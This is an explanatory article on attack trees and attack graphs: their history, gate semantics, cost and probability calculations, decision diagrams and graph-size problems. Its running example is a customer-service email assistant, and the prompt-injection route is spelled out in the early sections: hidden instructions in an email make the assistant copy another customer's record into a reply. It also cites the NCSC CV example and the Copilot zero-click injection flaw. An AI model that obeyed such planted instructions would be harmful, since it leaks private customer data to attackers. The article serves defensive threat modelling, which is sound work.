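# Attack trees and attack graphs for AI-enabled systems, and their automatic generation from vulnerability databases

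## What are attack trees and attack graphs?

Attack trees and attack graphs are diagrams that help security analysts work out how someone could combine several actions to break into a system or misuse it. An attack tree starts from one thing the attacker wants and splits it into smaller and smaller steps. An attack graph starts from a description of a particular system and maps the ways an attacker could move through it. Analysts use both for threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack a system, how, and what to do about it. Researchers developed them in the 1990s for ordinary computers and networks. Analysts now also draw them for AI-enabled systems, which combine ordinary software with at least one learned model and that model's data and tools.

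### An attack tree for an email assistant

Suppose a company connects a language model to its customer-service inbox. The model reads each incoming email, looks up the sender in the customer database and sends a reply. Anyone can write to the address.

This design opens the assistant to prompt injection, which *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) defines as an adversary putting instructions into the content a model processes, so that the model departs from its intended behaviour. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve the candidate. The line works without the applicant touching the recruiter's system, because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and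 the applicant's text as one stream, with no firm boundary between them.

The attacker here is an outsider with an email account. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026), a paper on spotting such injections, assumes much the same adversary, someone who can write emails, watch how the assistant responds and try again, but who cannot see the model's weights or the application's internals. This outsider wants to read another customer's record. An attack tree for that goal might look like this, with the word in brackets after a node showing how its children combine:

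- Read a customer's record (OR)
  - Make the assistant send the record (SAND)
    - Send an email containing hidden instructions
    - Get the assistant to look up the customer and copy the record into a reply
    - Receive the reply
  - Log in as an employee (AND)
    - Obtain the employee's password (OR)
      - Lure the employee to a fake login page
      - Buy the password from an earlier data breach
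    - Steal the employee's physical security key
  - Break into the database server (SAND)
    - Gain a foothold on the office network
    - Exploit an unpatched flaw in the database software

The top node, called the root, is the attacker's overall goal. The nodes at the ends of the branches are attack steps, which are actions the analyst has chosen not to split any further. How far to split is a matter of judgement. For example, an analyst worried about burglars would probably expand "Steal the security key" into a small tree of its own.

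The words in brackets are gates. An OR gate requires any one child: the attacker needs only one of the three main routes. An AND gate requires every child, in whatever order, so the thief may take the key before or after getting the password. SAND, short for sequential AND, requires every child in the stated order. The reply cannot arrive before the email goes out. Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues (2015), in *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction*, gave the SAND gate its first formal definition, and their grammar for a tree $t$ fits on one line:

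$$t ::= b \mid \mathrm{OR}(t,\dots,t) \mid \mathrm{AND}(t,\dots,t) \mid \mathrm{SAND}(t,\dots,t)$$

Here $b$ is any attack step. A tree is either a single step or a gate applied to smaller trees. With shortened step names, the tree above becomes OR(SAND(send, copy, receive), AND(OR(lure, buy), key), SAND(foothold, exploit)).

Analysts can read the possible attacks from this form. If the order of steps is ignored, an attack is a set of steps that together satisfy the root, and it is minimal if removing any step makes it fail. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) gives a tree for stealing a PIN, in which stealing the victim's notebook is one minimal attack and intercepting transactions that use weak encryption is another. The email assistant's tree has four minimal attacks: the injection route, the fake page plus the key, the bought password plus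 the key, and the break-in. Analysts can also assign costs or probabilities to the steps and combine them up the tree to get a value for the root.

Each path from a leaf to the root is a complete attack when all the gates are OR gates, but not always when some are AND gates. In the login branch, the path through "buy the password" leaves out the security key, so an attacker who followed it could not log in. Some work still treats every root-to-leaf path as a complete attack scenario, including *ThreatForest* (2026), which describes a system of language-model agents that draw attack trees.

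The injection route is also an attack chain, a sequence of attack steps in which each step makes the next possible. The password and the key do not form a chain because having one does not help the thief get the other.

The node "Get the assistant to copy the record" fits awkwardly in the tree because it describes what happens inside the assistant if the hidden instructions work, more than an action by the attacker. A model may follow those instructions on one attempt and ignore them on the next. The formalism leaves open what a node should represent. Oliveira and colleagues found that the literature agrees on what the root means, but that authors describe the nodes below it as steps, subgoals, undesired events or attacker actions, sometimes mixing these within one tree. In their view, this looseness is convenient for calculation, because the same algorithm runs whatever the nodes represent,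 but it makes the results less meaningful, because a minimal attack is only as good as the description of the attack it is based on.

### What an attack graph adds

An analyst has to choose the root of an attack tree before drawing anything else. This is a limitation when a defender has seen part of an intrusion but does not know what the intruder is after, a problem that *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (Eze, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve. The analyst also has to think of the branches. *Attack Trees* (1999), the article by cryptographer Bruce Schneier that made the method popular, recommends listing the attacker's possible goals, trying to think of every attack on each one, repeating the process down the tree, and then giving the result to another person to add whatever is missing, possibly over several months. Schneier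 admitted that there is always a chance of forgetting an attack. For large systems, *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (Konsta, Spiga and colleagues, 2023) calls the manual work tedious, error-prone and non-exhaustive.

An attack graph replaces much of that brainstorming with a mechanical search. In the version that Phillips and Swiler, in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, proposed in 1998, a program takes three inputs:

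- attack templates, which describe generic attacks and the conditions each one needs, such as a certain operating system version;
- a configuration file, which lists the machines, their software and how the network connects them;
- an attacker profile, which lists what the attacker can already do.

The program matches the templates against the configuration and the profile to produce a graph. Each node is a stage of the attack, for instance which machines the attacker has reached and with what privileges. Each edge is a single action that moves the attack to another stage.

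For the email company, the configuration would record that the inbox accepts mail from anyone, that the assistant can query the database and write to any address, and that staff laptops can connect to the database server. One template might state that anyone who can put text in front of an assistant may be able to direct its tools. Another might state that an employee who receives an attachment from a trusted sender may open it, giving the attacker the laptop. A third could cover the unpatched database software. By chaining these templates, the program would find the injection route in the tree. It would also find a longer route, in which the attacker directs the assistant to email a malicious attachment to an employee, takes over the employee's laptop, and attacks the database server from there. The tree above has no such route because it keeps the assistant and the server in separate branches.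 Phillips and Swiler noted that every path in their own graphs is an attack, including paths made of many known attacks that nobody has yet combined.

They contrasted this with vulnerability scanners, programs that check a machine against a list of known problems. Scanners of that time gave the administrator a list of things to fix on each machine, but didn't check whether all the conditions for a complete attack held or whether two minor problems could combine into a serious one.

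Formally, Konsta and colleagues describe an attack graph by four components, $G = (S, \to, S_0, S_s)$. All the states together make up $S$, and the arrow stands for the transitions that lead from one state to another. The attacker begins in one of the states in $S_0$ and succeeds on reaching any state in $S_s$. An attack is any sequence of transitions from a state in $S_0$ to one in $S_s$. $S_s$ can cover several goals, so the company could use one graph to analyse attacks on customer records, payroll and the chief executive's mailbox. The graph can also contain loops. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), a paper on simulating cyber attacks, accordingly describes attack graphs as a generalised form of attack trees that allows cyclic dependencies and several objectives.

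An attack graph can show only the attacks its rules describe. If nobody has written a template for prompt injection, the program will draw no edge from the inbox to the assistant, and the company will look safer than it is. The number of combinations also rises steeply with the number of machines and flaws.

The two models are distinct in theory, but authors use their names loosely. Lallie, Debattista and Bal (2019), in *A Review of Attack Graph and Attack Tree Visual Syntax*, examined more than 180 published examples and counted over seventy ways of drawing attack graphs and over twenty ways of drawing attack trees, with no standard for either. Some of the differences affect what a reader would conclude. For example, many attack graphs show the preconditions of an exploit without marking whether the attacker needs all of them or just one. In one case the paper discusses, an attacker needs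 both access to a remote-login service and a user account on the machine launching the attack, but the drawing doesn't show that both are required. Attack trees usually show the attacker's exploits and leave the preconditions implicit. Many "trees" are also directed acyclic graphs (graphs with one-way edges and no loops) rather than trees in the mathematical sense, because one step can feed into two branches. It is therefore safest to check what a published diagram's nodes and edges stand for before relying on its title.

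### Where the two models came from

Attack trees descend from fault trees, which safety engineers use to trace an accident back to the component failures that could cause it. A fault tree puts an unwanted event, such as a loss of power, at the top and joins possible causes below it with AND and OR gates. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) credits J. D. Weiss with the first graphical technique for modelling attacks, the "threat logic tree" of 1991. Weiss's example was gaining administrator rights on a Unix computer. Edward Amoroso described threat trees in a 1994 textbook. Bruce Schneier filed a patent application on attack trees in December 1996, and according to Kordy and colleagues the name first appeared in a 1998 paper by Chris Salter, Schneier and others.

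Most authors cite Schneier's 1999 article in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. Its first example is a tree for opening a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for a faulty installation. Learning the combination by eavesdropping is an AND node, because the thief must both listen in on the owner and get the owner to say it aloud. A second tree, for reading a message encrypted with the email program PGP, showed why drawing trees is useful. People worried about the length of PGP's encryption keys, but the tree included much easier attacks, such as recording the victim's keystrokes. Schneier also stressed that trees are reusable. The PGP tree can be part of a larger tree for attacking a whole computer, and whoever draws the larger one needs only the value at the PGP tree's root.

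Attack graphs appeared at almost the same time. Cynthia Phillips and Laura Swiler of Sandia National Laboratories argued that fault trees were a poor fit for networks because they cannot represent loops. For example, an intruder may start on one machine, move to two others, then return to the first with higher privileges and continue in a new direction. From 2002, Oleg Sheyner connected attack graphs with model checking, the automated search of a system's possible states. Many researchers then worked on keeping the graphs small enough to use.

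### Threat modelling and checklists

Attack trees and attack graphs supply part of a threat model, which as a whole covers the attacker's goals and abilities, the system's assets, and the defences worth paying for. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a paper on extracting attack graphs from penetration-testing logs, describes an attack graph as an artefact within the threat modelling process, which is more exact than calling it a threat model, as people sometimes do.

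Many teams begin with a checklist instead of an attack tree. The best known is STRIDE, which Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder devised at Microsoft in 1999. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team checks whether each threat applies to each part of its design. For the email assistant, the team might note under "information disclosure" that the assistant could send a record to the wrong person. Unlike the checklist, an attack tree also shows what an attacker would have to do to make that happen.

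*Attack Trees* (2014), a chapter of Adam Shostack's textbook on threat modelling, treats trees as an alternative to STRIDE for finding threats and as a way to organise threats found by other means. A team can also use STRIDE to check a finished tree for missing branches. Shostack considers creating new trees for general use hard even for security experts, and advises using an existing tree where a relevant one exists.

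### The public databases

Programs that automatically build attack trees or graphs draw on several public catalogues. One is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), in which each entry gives a public identifier and description for one known vulnerability. A CVE record from June 2025 concerns an assistant much like the one above. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the record, in which Microsoft states that AI command injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. PT Security's *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) adds that the attacker could deliver the malicious prompt in an email and that the victim did not have to click anything.

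Around the description sit the fields that a program can read most easily:

| Field | What it is | Value for this vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| CWE | A catalogue of weakness types | CWE-74, injection |
| CPE | A standard name for a product and version | Vendor "microsoft", product "365_copilot", no specific version |
| CVSS | A severity score from 0 to 10, with a vector describing access, complexity and impact | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from the NVD |
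| EPSS | The estimated probability that someone will exploit the flaw within 30 days | 0.0717 on 16 November 2026 |

Staff at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) add scores, weakness types and product names to CVE records, a job they call enrichment. For this flaw, the NVD and Microsoft agreed that an attacker could get in over the network, with low complexity, no prior privileges and no action by the user. They disagreed about the damage, as Microsoft judged that the attack could reach beyond the vulnerable component and alter some data, while the NVD judged that it could do neither. EPSS estimates how likely a flaw is to be exploited. It gave this one, which Microsoft rated critical, a 7% chance of exploitation within a month, higher than the figure for about 94% of scored vulnerabilities.

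Records also change. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), on the site of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the same flaw under CWE-77, command injection, in a version last modified in August 2025. A program that sorts flaws by weakness type would therefore have classified this one differently depending on when it read the record. Neither category is specific to language models.

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains three further catalogues, which describe attack methods rather than individual flaws. CAPEC lists general attack patterns. ATT&CK lists techniques that analysts have seen real attackers use, such as phishing, and ATLAS is a similar catalogue for attacks on AI systems. Someone drawing the email assistant's tree could find the fake login page in ATT&CK and the hidden instructions in ATLAS, and would look up the flaw in the unpatched database software by its CVE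 number.

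## What can be calculated from an attack tree?

An analyst who has drawn the email assistant's tree will probably want to know which attack is cheapest, how long it takes and how likely it is to work. To combine the values of the steps up the tree, the analyst needs one rule for each kind of gate. A spreadsheet is enough for a small tree. Whether the answer at the root is right depends on the rules and the shape of the tree, which is easier to explain after defining what a tree means.

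### A tree as a set of attacks

*Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) defines the meaning of a tree as the set of attacks it describes, called its attack suite. A single attack step gives one attack containing only that step. An OR gate collects the attacks of all its children. An AND gate merges one attack from each child, in every possible combination. The paper's main example is a tree for getting a free lunch, in which the branch "Eat-n-run" requires the diner to order a meal and then leave, either through the bathroom window or by running. This branch contributes two of the tree's six attacks.

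The intermediate nodes drop out of this meaning, so trees with different layouts can mean the same thing. For instance, one tree for spying on someone's password has a node for preparing the victim, which splits into approaching the victim and making small talk, and a second node for watching the keystrokes. A flat AND over the three steps has the same attack suite. Mauw and Oostdijk proved that two trees have the same suite exactly when an analyst can turn one into the other with two moves, run forwards or backwards. One move dissolves an AND nested inside another AND. The other multiplies out a choice:

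$$\mathrm{AND}(x, \mathrm{OR}(y,z)) \;\longleftrightarrow\; \mathrm{OR}(\mathrm{AND}(x,y), \mathrm{AND}(x,z))$$

### When values can travel from the leaves to the root

The most literal way to calculate something from a tree is to list every attack, work out a value for each, and then compare them. For minimum cost, that means adding up the steps of each attack and taking the smallest total. In general, if $\alpha(a)$ is the value of step $a$, $\triangle$ combines the steps within an attack, $\triangledown$ combines the attacks, and $S(T)$ is the attack suite, then

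$$\alpha(T) = \underset{A \in S(T)}{\triangledown} \; \underset{a \in A}{\triangle} \; \alpha(a)$$

The list of attacks can be long even for a small tree. An AND gate over ten OR gates with two steps each has 20 steps but $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ attacks. A faster method starts from the leaves and applies $\triangledown$ at each OR gate and $\triangle$ at each AND gate, visiting each node once.

Mauw and Oostdijk showed that the shortcut gives the same answer as the full list if the order and grouping of the values make no difference to either operation, and if $\triangle$ distributes over $\triangledown$:

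$$x \triangle (y \triangledown z) = (x \triangle y) \triangledown (x \triangle z)$$

This condition applies the earlier multiplying-out step to values instead of trees. It guarantees that redrawing a tree without changing its meaning also leaves its value unchanged. Minimum cost satisfies this condition because $x + \min(y,z) = \min(x+y, x+z)$.

Their example of a measure that fails is the cost of defending against every attack. To stop one attack, a defender needs to block only its cheapest step, so AND takes the minimum. Stopping all the attacks costs the sum of stopping each one, so OR takes the sum. If blocking $x$ costs 2 and blocking either $y$ or $z$ costs 3, the rule gives $\min(2, 3+3) = 2$ on AND(x, OR(y,z)). On the multiplied-out version, OR(AND(x,y), AND(x,z)), it gives $\min(2,3) + \min(2,3) = 4$. Here 2 is the more sensible answer, since 4 counts the cost of blocking $x$ twice,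 but a rule that gives different values to equivalent trees can't be trusted.

Pruning also requires care. Schneier suggested cutting a tree down to the attacks that meet some condition, such as a cost limit, by deleting the nodes that fail it. In the password-spying tree, suppose each of the three steps costs 5, so preparing the victim costs 10 and the whole attack costs 15. If an analyst deletes every node that costs exactly 10, the preparation disappears and the tree describes someone who reads the password without going near the victim. The condition "costs at most 100" is safe because if a whole attack costs at most 100, so does each of its parts.

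### Cost and probability on one tree

In a small attack tree for logging in as an employee, the attacker can pay an insider, which costs 200 and works with probability 0.2. Otherwise the attacker must both lure the employee to a fake login page (cost 20, probability 0.5) and steal the employee's security key (cost 30, probability 0.4).

The minimum cost of an attack is the sum of the children's costs at an AND node and the smallest of the children's costs at an OR node. The second branch costs $20 + 30 = 50$, so the root costs $\min(200, 50) = 50$.

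For probability, AND multiplies, and OR is one minus the product of the failures. The second branch succeeds with probability $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, and the root is

$$1 - (1-0.2)(1-0.2) = 0.36$$

The 0.36 assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently and that the attacker is willing to try both branches. It shouldn't be paired with the cost of 50, because an attacker who spends 50 succeeds with probability 0.2, and one who wants the full 0.36 must be ready to spend 250. If the attacker will choose only one branch, the OR gate should take the maximum, which is 0.2. Both figures are called "probability" in the literature, so a reader needs to check which one a tool reports.

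The 0.36 rule also fails Mauw and Oostdijk's condition. With OR defined as one minus the product of the failure probabilities, the two sides of the equation are $xy + xz - xyz$ and $xy + xz - x^2yz$. But Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga point out in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) that the leaf-to-root calculation still works on a true tree. Branches with no steps in common are independent, so the ordinary rules of probability apply at each gate.

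*Attack tree metrics are operad algebras* (2024) lists this total probability among the measures that no earlier general framework covers. It also says that researchers often define a measure to fit their own algorithm, so two papers can use incompatible definitions of even a basic measure such as minimum time. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) proposes a framework meant to cover all the measures in common use.

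### When two branches share a step

In many attack trees, one step feeds two branches. Suppose a stolen laptop ($a$) is useful either with the saved passwords on it ($b$) or with its open connection to the office network ($c$). The tree is OR(AND(a,b), AND(a,c)), and each step succeeds independently with probability 0.5. Calculating from leaves to root gives 0.25 for each AND and $1 - 0.75^2 = 0.4375$ for the OR. But the attacker needs the laptop and at least one of the other two, which has probability $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$. The leaf-to-root result is too high because it treats one theft as two independent thefts.

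Here the analyst can redraw the tree as AND(a, OR(b,c)), where $a$ appears once, and get 0.375 directly. Some trees can't be redrawn without repeating a step. For example, if any two of three steps are enough for an attack, every tree built from AND and OR gates repeats a step.

The rule can also underestimate the probability. In AND(OR($a$, $b$), OR($b$, $c$)), with every probability at 0.5, it gives 0.5625, but the true value is 0.625. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use the same tree to show the error for cost. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ cost 3, 2 and 4, the rule counts $b$ twice and returns 4, but an attacker can satisfy both gates by performing $b$ once, at a cost of 2. For costs, the error can only make an attack look more expensive than it is, and so make the system look safer.

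Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the attacker has to repeat the step. An attacker needs to steal a laptop only once but may have to bribe a guard again for each visit. Mauw and Oostdijk define an attack as a multiset, which can contain the same step more than once, and under that definition 4 is correct. They note that analysts could use ordinary sets instead if the rules also satisfied $x \triangle x = x$, so that counting a step twice would change nothing.

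The leaf-to-root method gives the correct result for some measures even when a tree has shared steps. For example, the skill an attack requires is that of its hardest step, so counting that step twice doesn't change the result. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that the method is correct for trees with shared steps if repeating a value makes no difference to either of the operations that combine values, and adding steps to an attack never improves its value.

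| Measure | OR gate | AND gate | Always correct with shared steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum cost | Minimum | Sum | No |
| Minimum skill | Minimum | Maximum | Yes |
| Minimum time, steps in parallel | Minimum | Maximum | Yes |
| Maximum damage | Maximum | Sum | No |
| Probability of the likeliest attack | Maximum | Product | No |
| Probability that any attack succeeds | One minus the product of the failures | Product | No |

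### Decision diagrams

For the other measures there is probably no shortcut that is always fast. Budde and Stoelinga (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, proved that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. In a simple version, each variable in the formula gets two steps, "make it true" and "make it false", joined by an OR gate. Each clause gets an OR gate over the steps that would satisfy it, and an AND gate joins all the OR gates. With $n$ variables, a successful attack with exactly $n$ steps exists only if some assignment makes the whole formula true, so a fast way to find the smallest attack would also solve the logic problem quickly.

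The practical method, which Budde and Stoelinga proposed and later refined with Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, converts the tree into a binary decision diagram, a flowchart that branches on one attack step at a time and ends in "success" or "failure". For the laptop tree, the diagram branches first on $a$. If $a$ fails, the attack fails. If $a$ succeeds, the diagram branches on $b$. If $b$ succeeds, the attack succeeds. If $b$ fails, $c$ decides the outcome.

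Each step appears at most once on any path, so no step is counted twice. The calculation runs backwards through the flowchart. The value at each question is the value of its "no" exit times the step's chance of failing, plus the value of its "yes" exit times the step's chance of success. At $c$ the value is 0.5, at $b$ it is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75$, and at $a$ it is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$. For minimum cost, the value at each question is either the "no" value or the sum of the "yes" value and the step's cost, whichever is smaller.

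The work is proportional to the number of questions in the flowchart, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of steps. The number of questions also depends heavily on their order, and finding the best order is NP-hard, so programs rely on rules of thumb. Programs can also save work by looking for modules, which are parts of the tree that connect to the rest only through their own top node. A program can solve a module separately and replace it with a single step that has the resulting value. It then needs the slow method only where branches share steps.

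The flowchart also gives the next-best attacks, because each successful path through it has a length, and standard algorithms can find the $k$ shortest. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ cost 3, 1 and 4 in AND(OR(a,b), OR(b,c)), the cheapest attack is $b$ alone, at 1, and the second is $a$ with $c$, at 7. Blocking $b$ therefore raises the attacker's minimum cost from 1 to 7.

Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, timed Python versions of the two approaches on a desktop computer, using randomly generated trees that included defences. For trees of 300 to 325 nodes, the leaf-to-root method took about a thousandth of a second and the decision diagrams about 1,000 seconds. Trying every combination of attacks and defences took nearly 10,000 seconds for some trees with fewer than 50 nodes. On trees without defences, their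 diagram algorithm is identical to that of Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, but the timings are for the harder problem with defences. Copae and colleagues found few published trees with more than 50 nodes, partly because organisations keep large ones confidential. The diagram method is therefore fast enough for most hand-drawn trees, and speed is a concern mainly for trees that programs generate.

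### Order and time

The order of the steps doesn't change their total cost, so a SAND gate can use the AND rule for cost. For time, each gate has its own rule. OR takes the minimum, AND takes the maximum because its children can run in parallel, and SAND takes the sum. If luring the employee takes three days and stealing the key takes four, the login takes four days. If getting onto the office network takes five days and exploiting the database takes two, the break-in takes seven. If the attacker can do only one thing at a time, AND also takes the sum, and the login takes seven days.

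Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that the leaf-to-root method handles SAND gates on true trees, provided that the SAND operation distributes over the AND and OR operations and AND distributes over OR. For this, they had to redefine an attack as a set of steps together with a record of which steps must finish before which others start. *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling* (Gadyatskaya, Mauw and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar definition that Jhawar and colleagues introduced. It represents each attack as a graph, built by joining smaller graphs end to end for SAND and side by side for AND.

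This stricter meaning has some odd results. In SAND(OR(a,b), OR(b,c)), doing $a$ and then $c$ succeeds, but an attacker who also does $b$ fails, because $b$ belongs to both stages and cannot come before itself. SAND(a, AND(b,c)) requires $a$ to finish before either $b$ or $c$ begins. If $a$ is getting onto the network and $b$ is writing the exploit, a real attacker could write the exploit while waiting for access and finish sooner than the calculated minimum time.

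Trees with both SAND gates and shared steps are the hardest case. Ordinary decision diagrams ignore the order of steps, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues left an efficient general method as an open problem. *Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2021) had already given a method for minimum time alone. It expresses the tree as linear constraints that a standard optimisation program can solve, which considerably shortened the calculation in experiments on large synthetic trees.

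### Adding the defender

Kordy, Mauw, Radomirović and Schweitzer extended attack trees into attack-defence trees, which also show countermeasures. In the version that Copae and colleagues use, an inhibition gate connects an attack to a defence, and the attack succeeds at that gate only if the defence is inactive. Attackers can also counter defences. In one of Copae and colleagues' examples, regular software updates block two attacks, but the attacker can disable the updates by hijacking the domain name system.

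Both sides now have costs, so the result is a list of trade-offs instead of one number. Copae and colleagues assume that the defender moves first and that the attacker sees the defences and picks the cheapest attack left. Suppose two attacks cost 5 and 10, and the defender can block the first for 4 and the second for 8. If the defender spends nothing, the attacker pays 5. If the defender spends 4, the attacker pays 10. If the defender spends 12, no attack is left. Spending 8 on the second defence alone doesn't help, because the attacker still pays 5. The useful options, (0, 5), (4, 10) and (12, impossible), form the Pareto front, the set of options for which no other option is at least as good on both costs and better on one. On a true tree, a program can compute the front from leaves to root by combining the children's fronts at each gate and discarding any option that another makes pointless.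 In the worst case the front doubles in size with every added defence, though in their case study it stayed very small.

That case study, a tree for stealing money through a cash machine or online banking, also shows that a shared step can change the defender's best first purchase. If the attacker must phish separately for the victim's username and password, the front is (0, 90), (30, 150) and (50, 165), and the best first purchase is a cover for the cash machine's keypad, for 30. If one phishing attack yields both, the front is (0, 80), (20, 90) and (50, 140), and the best first purchase is SMS authentication, for 20. Earlier work on the same tree had reported only the last figure in each list, 165 or 140, which is the attacker's cost when the defender has an unlimited budget.

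### Where the leaf values come from

All these methods take the values of the attack steps as given. Mauw and Oostdijk remark that choosing these values is the part that needs creativity, since the gate rules usually follow from the kind of value. The tree itself can be based on evidence. For instance, *How hard can it be?* (2024) computes a minimum cost on a tree for the opening stage of Wocao, a real attack campaign catalogued by MITRE. Probabilities are harder to obtain, and analysts may be tempted to take them from CVSS or EPSS.

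Dividing a CVSS score by ten gives a number between 0 and 1, but that number isn't the probability that an attack succeeds, because part of the score measures the damage the attack would do. Microsoft and the NVD disagreed only about the damage from the Copilot flaw, yet dividing their scores by ten would give the same attack a 93% or a 75% chance of success. CVSS can still help to rank flaws, and some programs average the scores up a tree for this purpose, but the result at the root isn't a probability.

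EPSS estimates the probability of a different event, that someone, somewhere, exploits the flaw within 30 days. That depends on how many attackers are interested and how many organisations run the product. A flaw in software that only three companies use might have a tiny EPSS value and still work every time against any of the three. The value also depends on the length of the window. If the Copilot flaw's chance stayed at 0.0717 and each month were independent, the chance over a year would be $1 - (1-0.0717)^{12}$, or about 0.59, although the attack would be no easier. Multiplying two EPSS values at an AND gate gives, at best, the chance that both flaws are exploited somewhere in the world, perhaps by unrelated attackers against unrelated victims.

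Each leaf needs the probability that a particular attacker, with a stated level of skill and number of tries, succeeds against this system. Penetration tests and past incidents can give rough estimates, and for a step such as hiding instructions in an email, testers can measure how often the attack works on the model. A range is often more honest than a single number. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show how to carry lower and upper bounds up a tree together with little extra work. This works for the login example because raising the probability of any step never lowers the probability at the root. Suppose the analyst estimates a probability of 0.1 to 0.3 that the insider accepts, 0.3 to 0.7 that the fake page works, and 0.2 to 0.6 that the theft of the key succeeds. The attacker's probability of logging in is then between 0.15 and 0.59.

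## Why do attack graphs grow so quickly, and how is their size kept down?

Most published attack trees are small, but a program can produce an attack graph with millions of nodes. The difference comes mostly from what a node stands for. The oldest kind of attack graph, such as Phillips and Swiler's, is state-based, meaning that each node describes the whole network at one moment of the attack.

### A node for every combination

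Suppose the email company has one flaw in its web server, one in its mail server and one in its remote-access server, and an outsider can exploit each directly. The attacker has either exploited each flaw or not, so there are $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ states. Twelve edges connect them, and the attacker can exploit the three flaws in six orders. With $n$ independent yes-or-no facts, there are $2^n$ states, $n \cdot 2^{n-1}$ edges and $n!$ orders. Twenty flaws give about a million states and ten million edges, and thirty give more than a billion states.

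Real graphs are smaller than this because some steps depend on others. Li and Hale (2025), in *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, simulated a network of 150 computers, about 30 of them vulnerable, in which the attacker had to take over a server before attacking the workstations behind it. Even so, the graph had 5,859,375 states and 56,640,625 edges, and took up 13.5 gigabytes. A server with two vulnerable workstations behind it can be in five conditions: intact, or taken over along with neither workstation, the first, the second or both. A server with one vulnerable workstation can be in three. Nine servers of the first kind and one of the second give $3 \times 5^9$ combinations, which is exactly the number of states in the graph.

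Oleg Sheyner and colleagues showed in 2002 how to generate such graphs with a model checker, in a paper that Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, a report for the US Air Force. The analyst describes the network as a set of variables and each type of attack by its preconditions and effects, then states a property that should always hold, for example that an outsider never gains administrator rights on the database machine without setting off an alarm. A model checker normally stops at the first sequence of steps that breaks the property, so Sheyner and colleagues modified the model checker NuSMV to return all such sequences. Their program finds the states the attacker can reach, discards those from which the attacker can no longer break the property, and keeps the transitions between the rest. They proved that the resulting graph contains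 every attack that the model allows, and only states that are part of one.

Sheyner and colleagues' small example had two target machines behind a firewall, four types of attack, and a detector watching the traffic between those machines and the outside. In one undetected attack, the intruder broke into the first machine through a flaw in its remote-login service, used it to plant a file that made the second machine trust it, logged in to the second machine, and exploited a local program there to become administrator. The model had 91 binary variables, so it had $2^{91}$ conceivable states, but the attacker could reach only 101 of them, and the program finished in about five seconds. They then added two machines, four types of attack, more vulnerabilities and a more flexible firewall, which raised the number of variables to 229 and the number of reachable states to 6,190. The program took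 two hours to produce the attack graph, which had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Most of that time was spent building the graph. Model checking took only five minutes, because NuSMV stores sets of states compactly as binary decision diagrams.

In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) later tried Sheyner's program on a network of ten machines with five vulnerabilities each. The program took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with ten million edges.

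### Assuming that the attacker never loses ground

In *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002), Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik pointed out that Sheyner's larger example needs at most 229 nodes, one for each variable, if the analyst assumes what they called monotonicity. This means that nothing the attacker does interferes with their ability to do anything else. Once a precondition of an exploit is true, it stays true, and no exploit can require that something be false.

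The order of the steps then no longer matters. An attacker who has taken over the web server can still take over the mail server, and vice versa, so a program doesn't need to track the two orders separately. It can assume that the attacker takes every possible step. In the example with three flaws, it records three facts instead of eight states.

The calculation starts with the facts that are true before the attack. The program finds every exploit whose preconditions are all true, adds their effects to the list of facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. With $|A|$ possible facts and $|E|$ exploits, there are at most about $|A|$ rounds, since every round but the last must add at least one fact. Each round checks $|E|$ exploits against up to $|A|$ facts, so the work grows at most in proportion to $|A|^2 \cdot |E|$. Ammann and colleagues applied this to a variant of Sheyner's small example.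 Once they had filled in the particular machines, 30 exploits were possible, and eight of those could be part of a minimal attack on the target. The eight combined into three attacks, one of which avoided the detector.

Some attacks break the assumption. Ammann and colleagues discuss several:

- An attacker who relays traffic through an intermediate machine uses up one of its ports, so that port isn't available for a second relay.
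- The exploit of the remote-login service crashes the service.
- The "Code Green" exploit patches the hole it came through.
- The defenders may catch the attacker and put an end to the attack.

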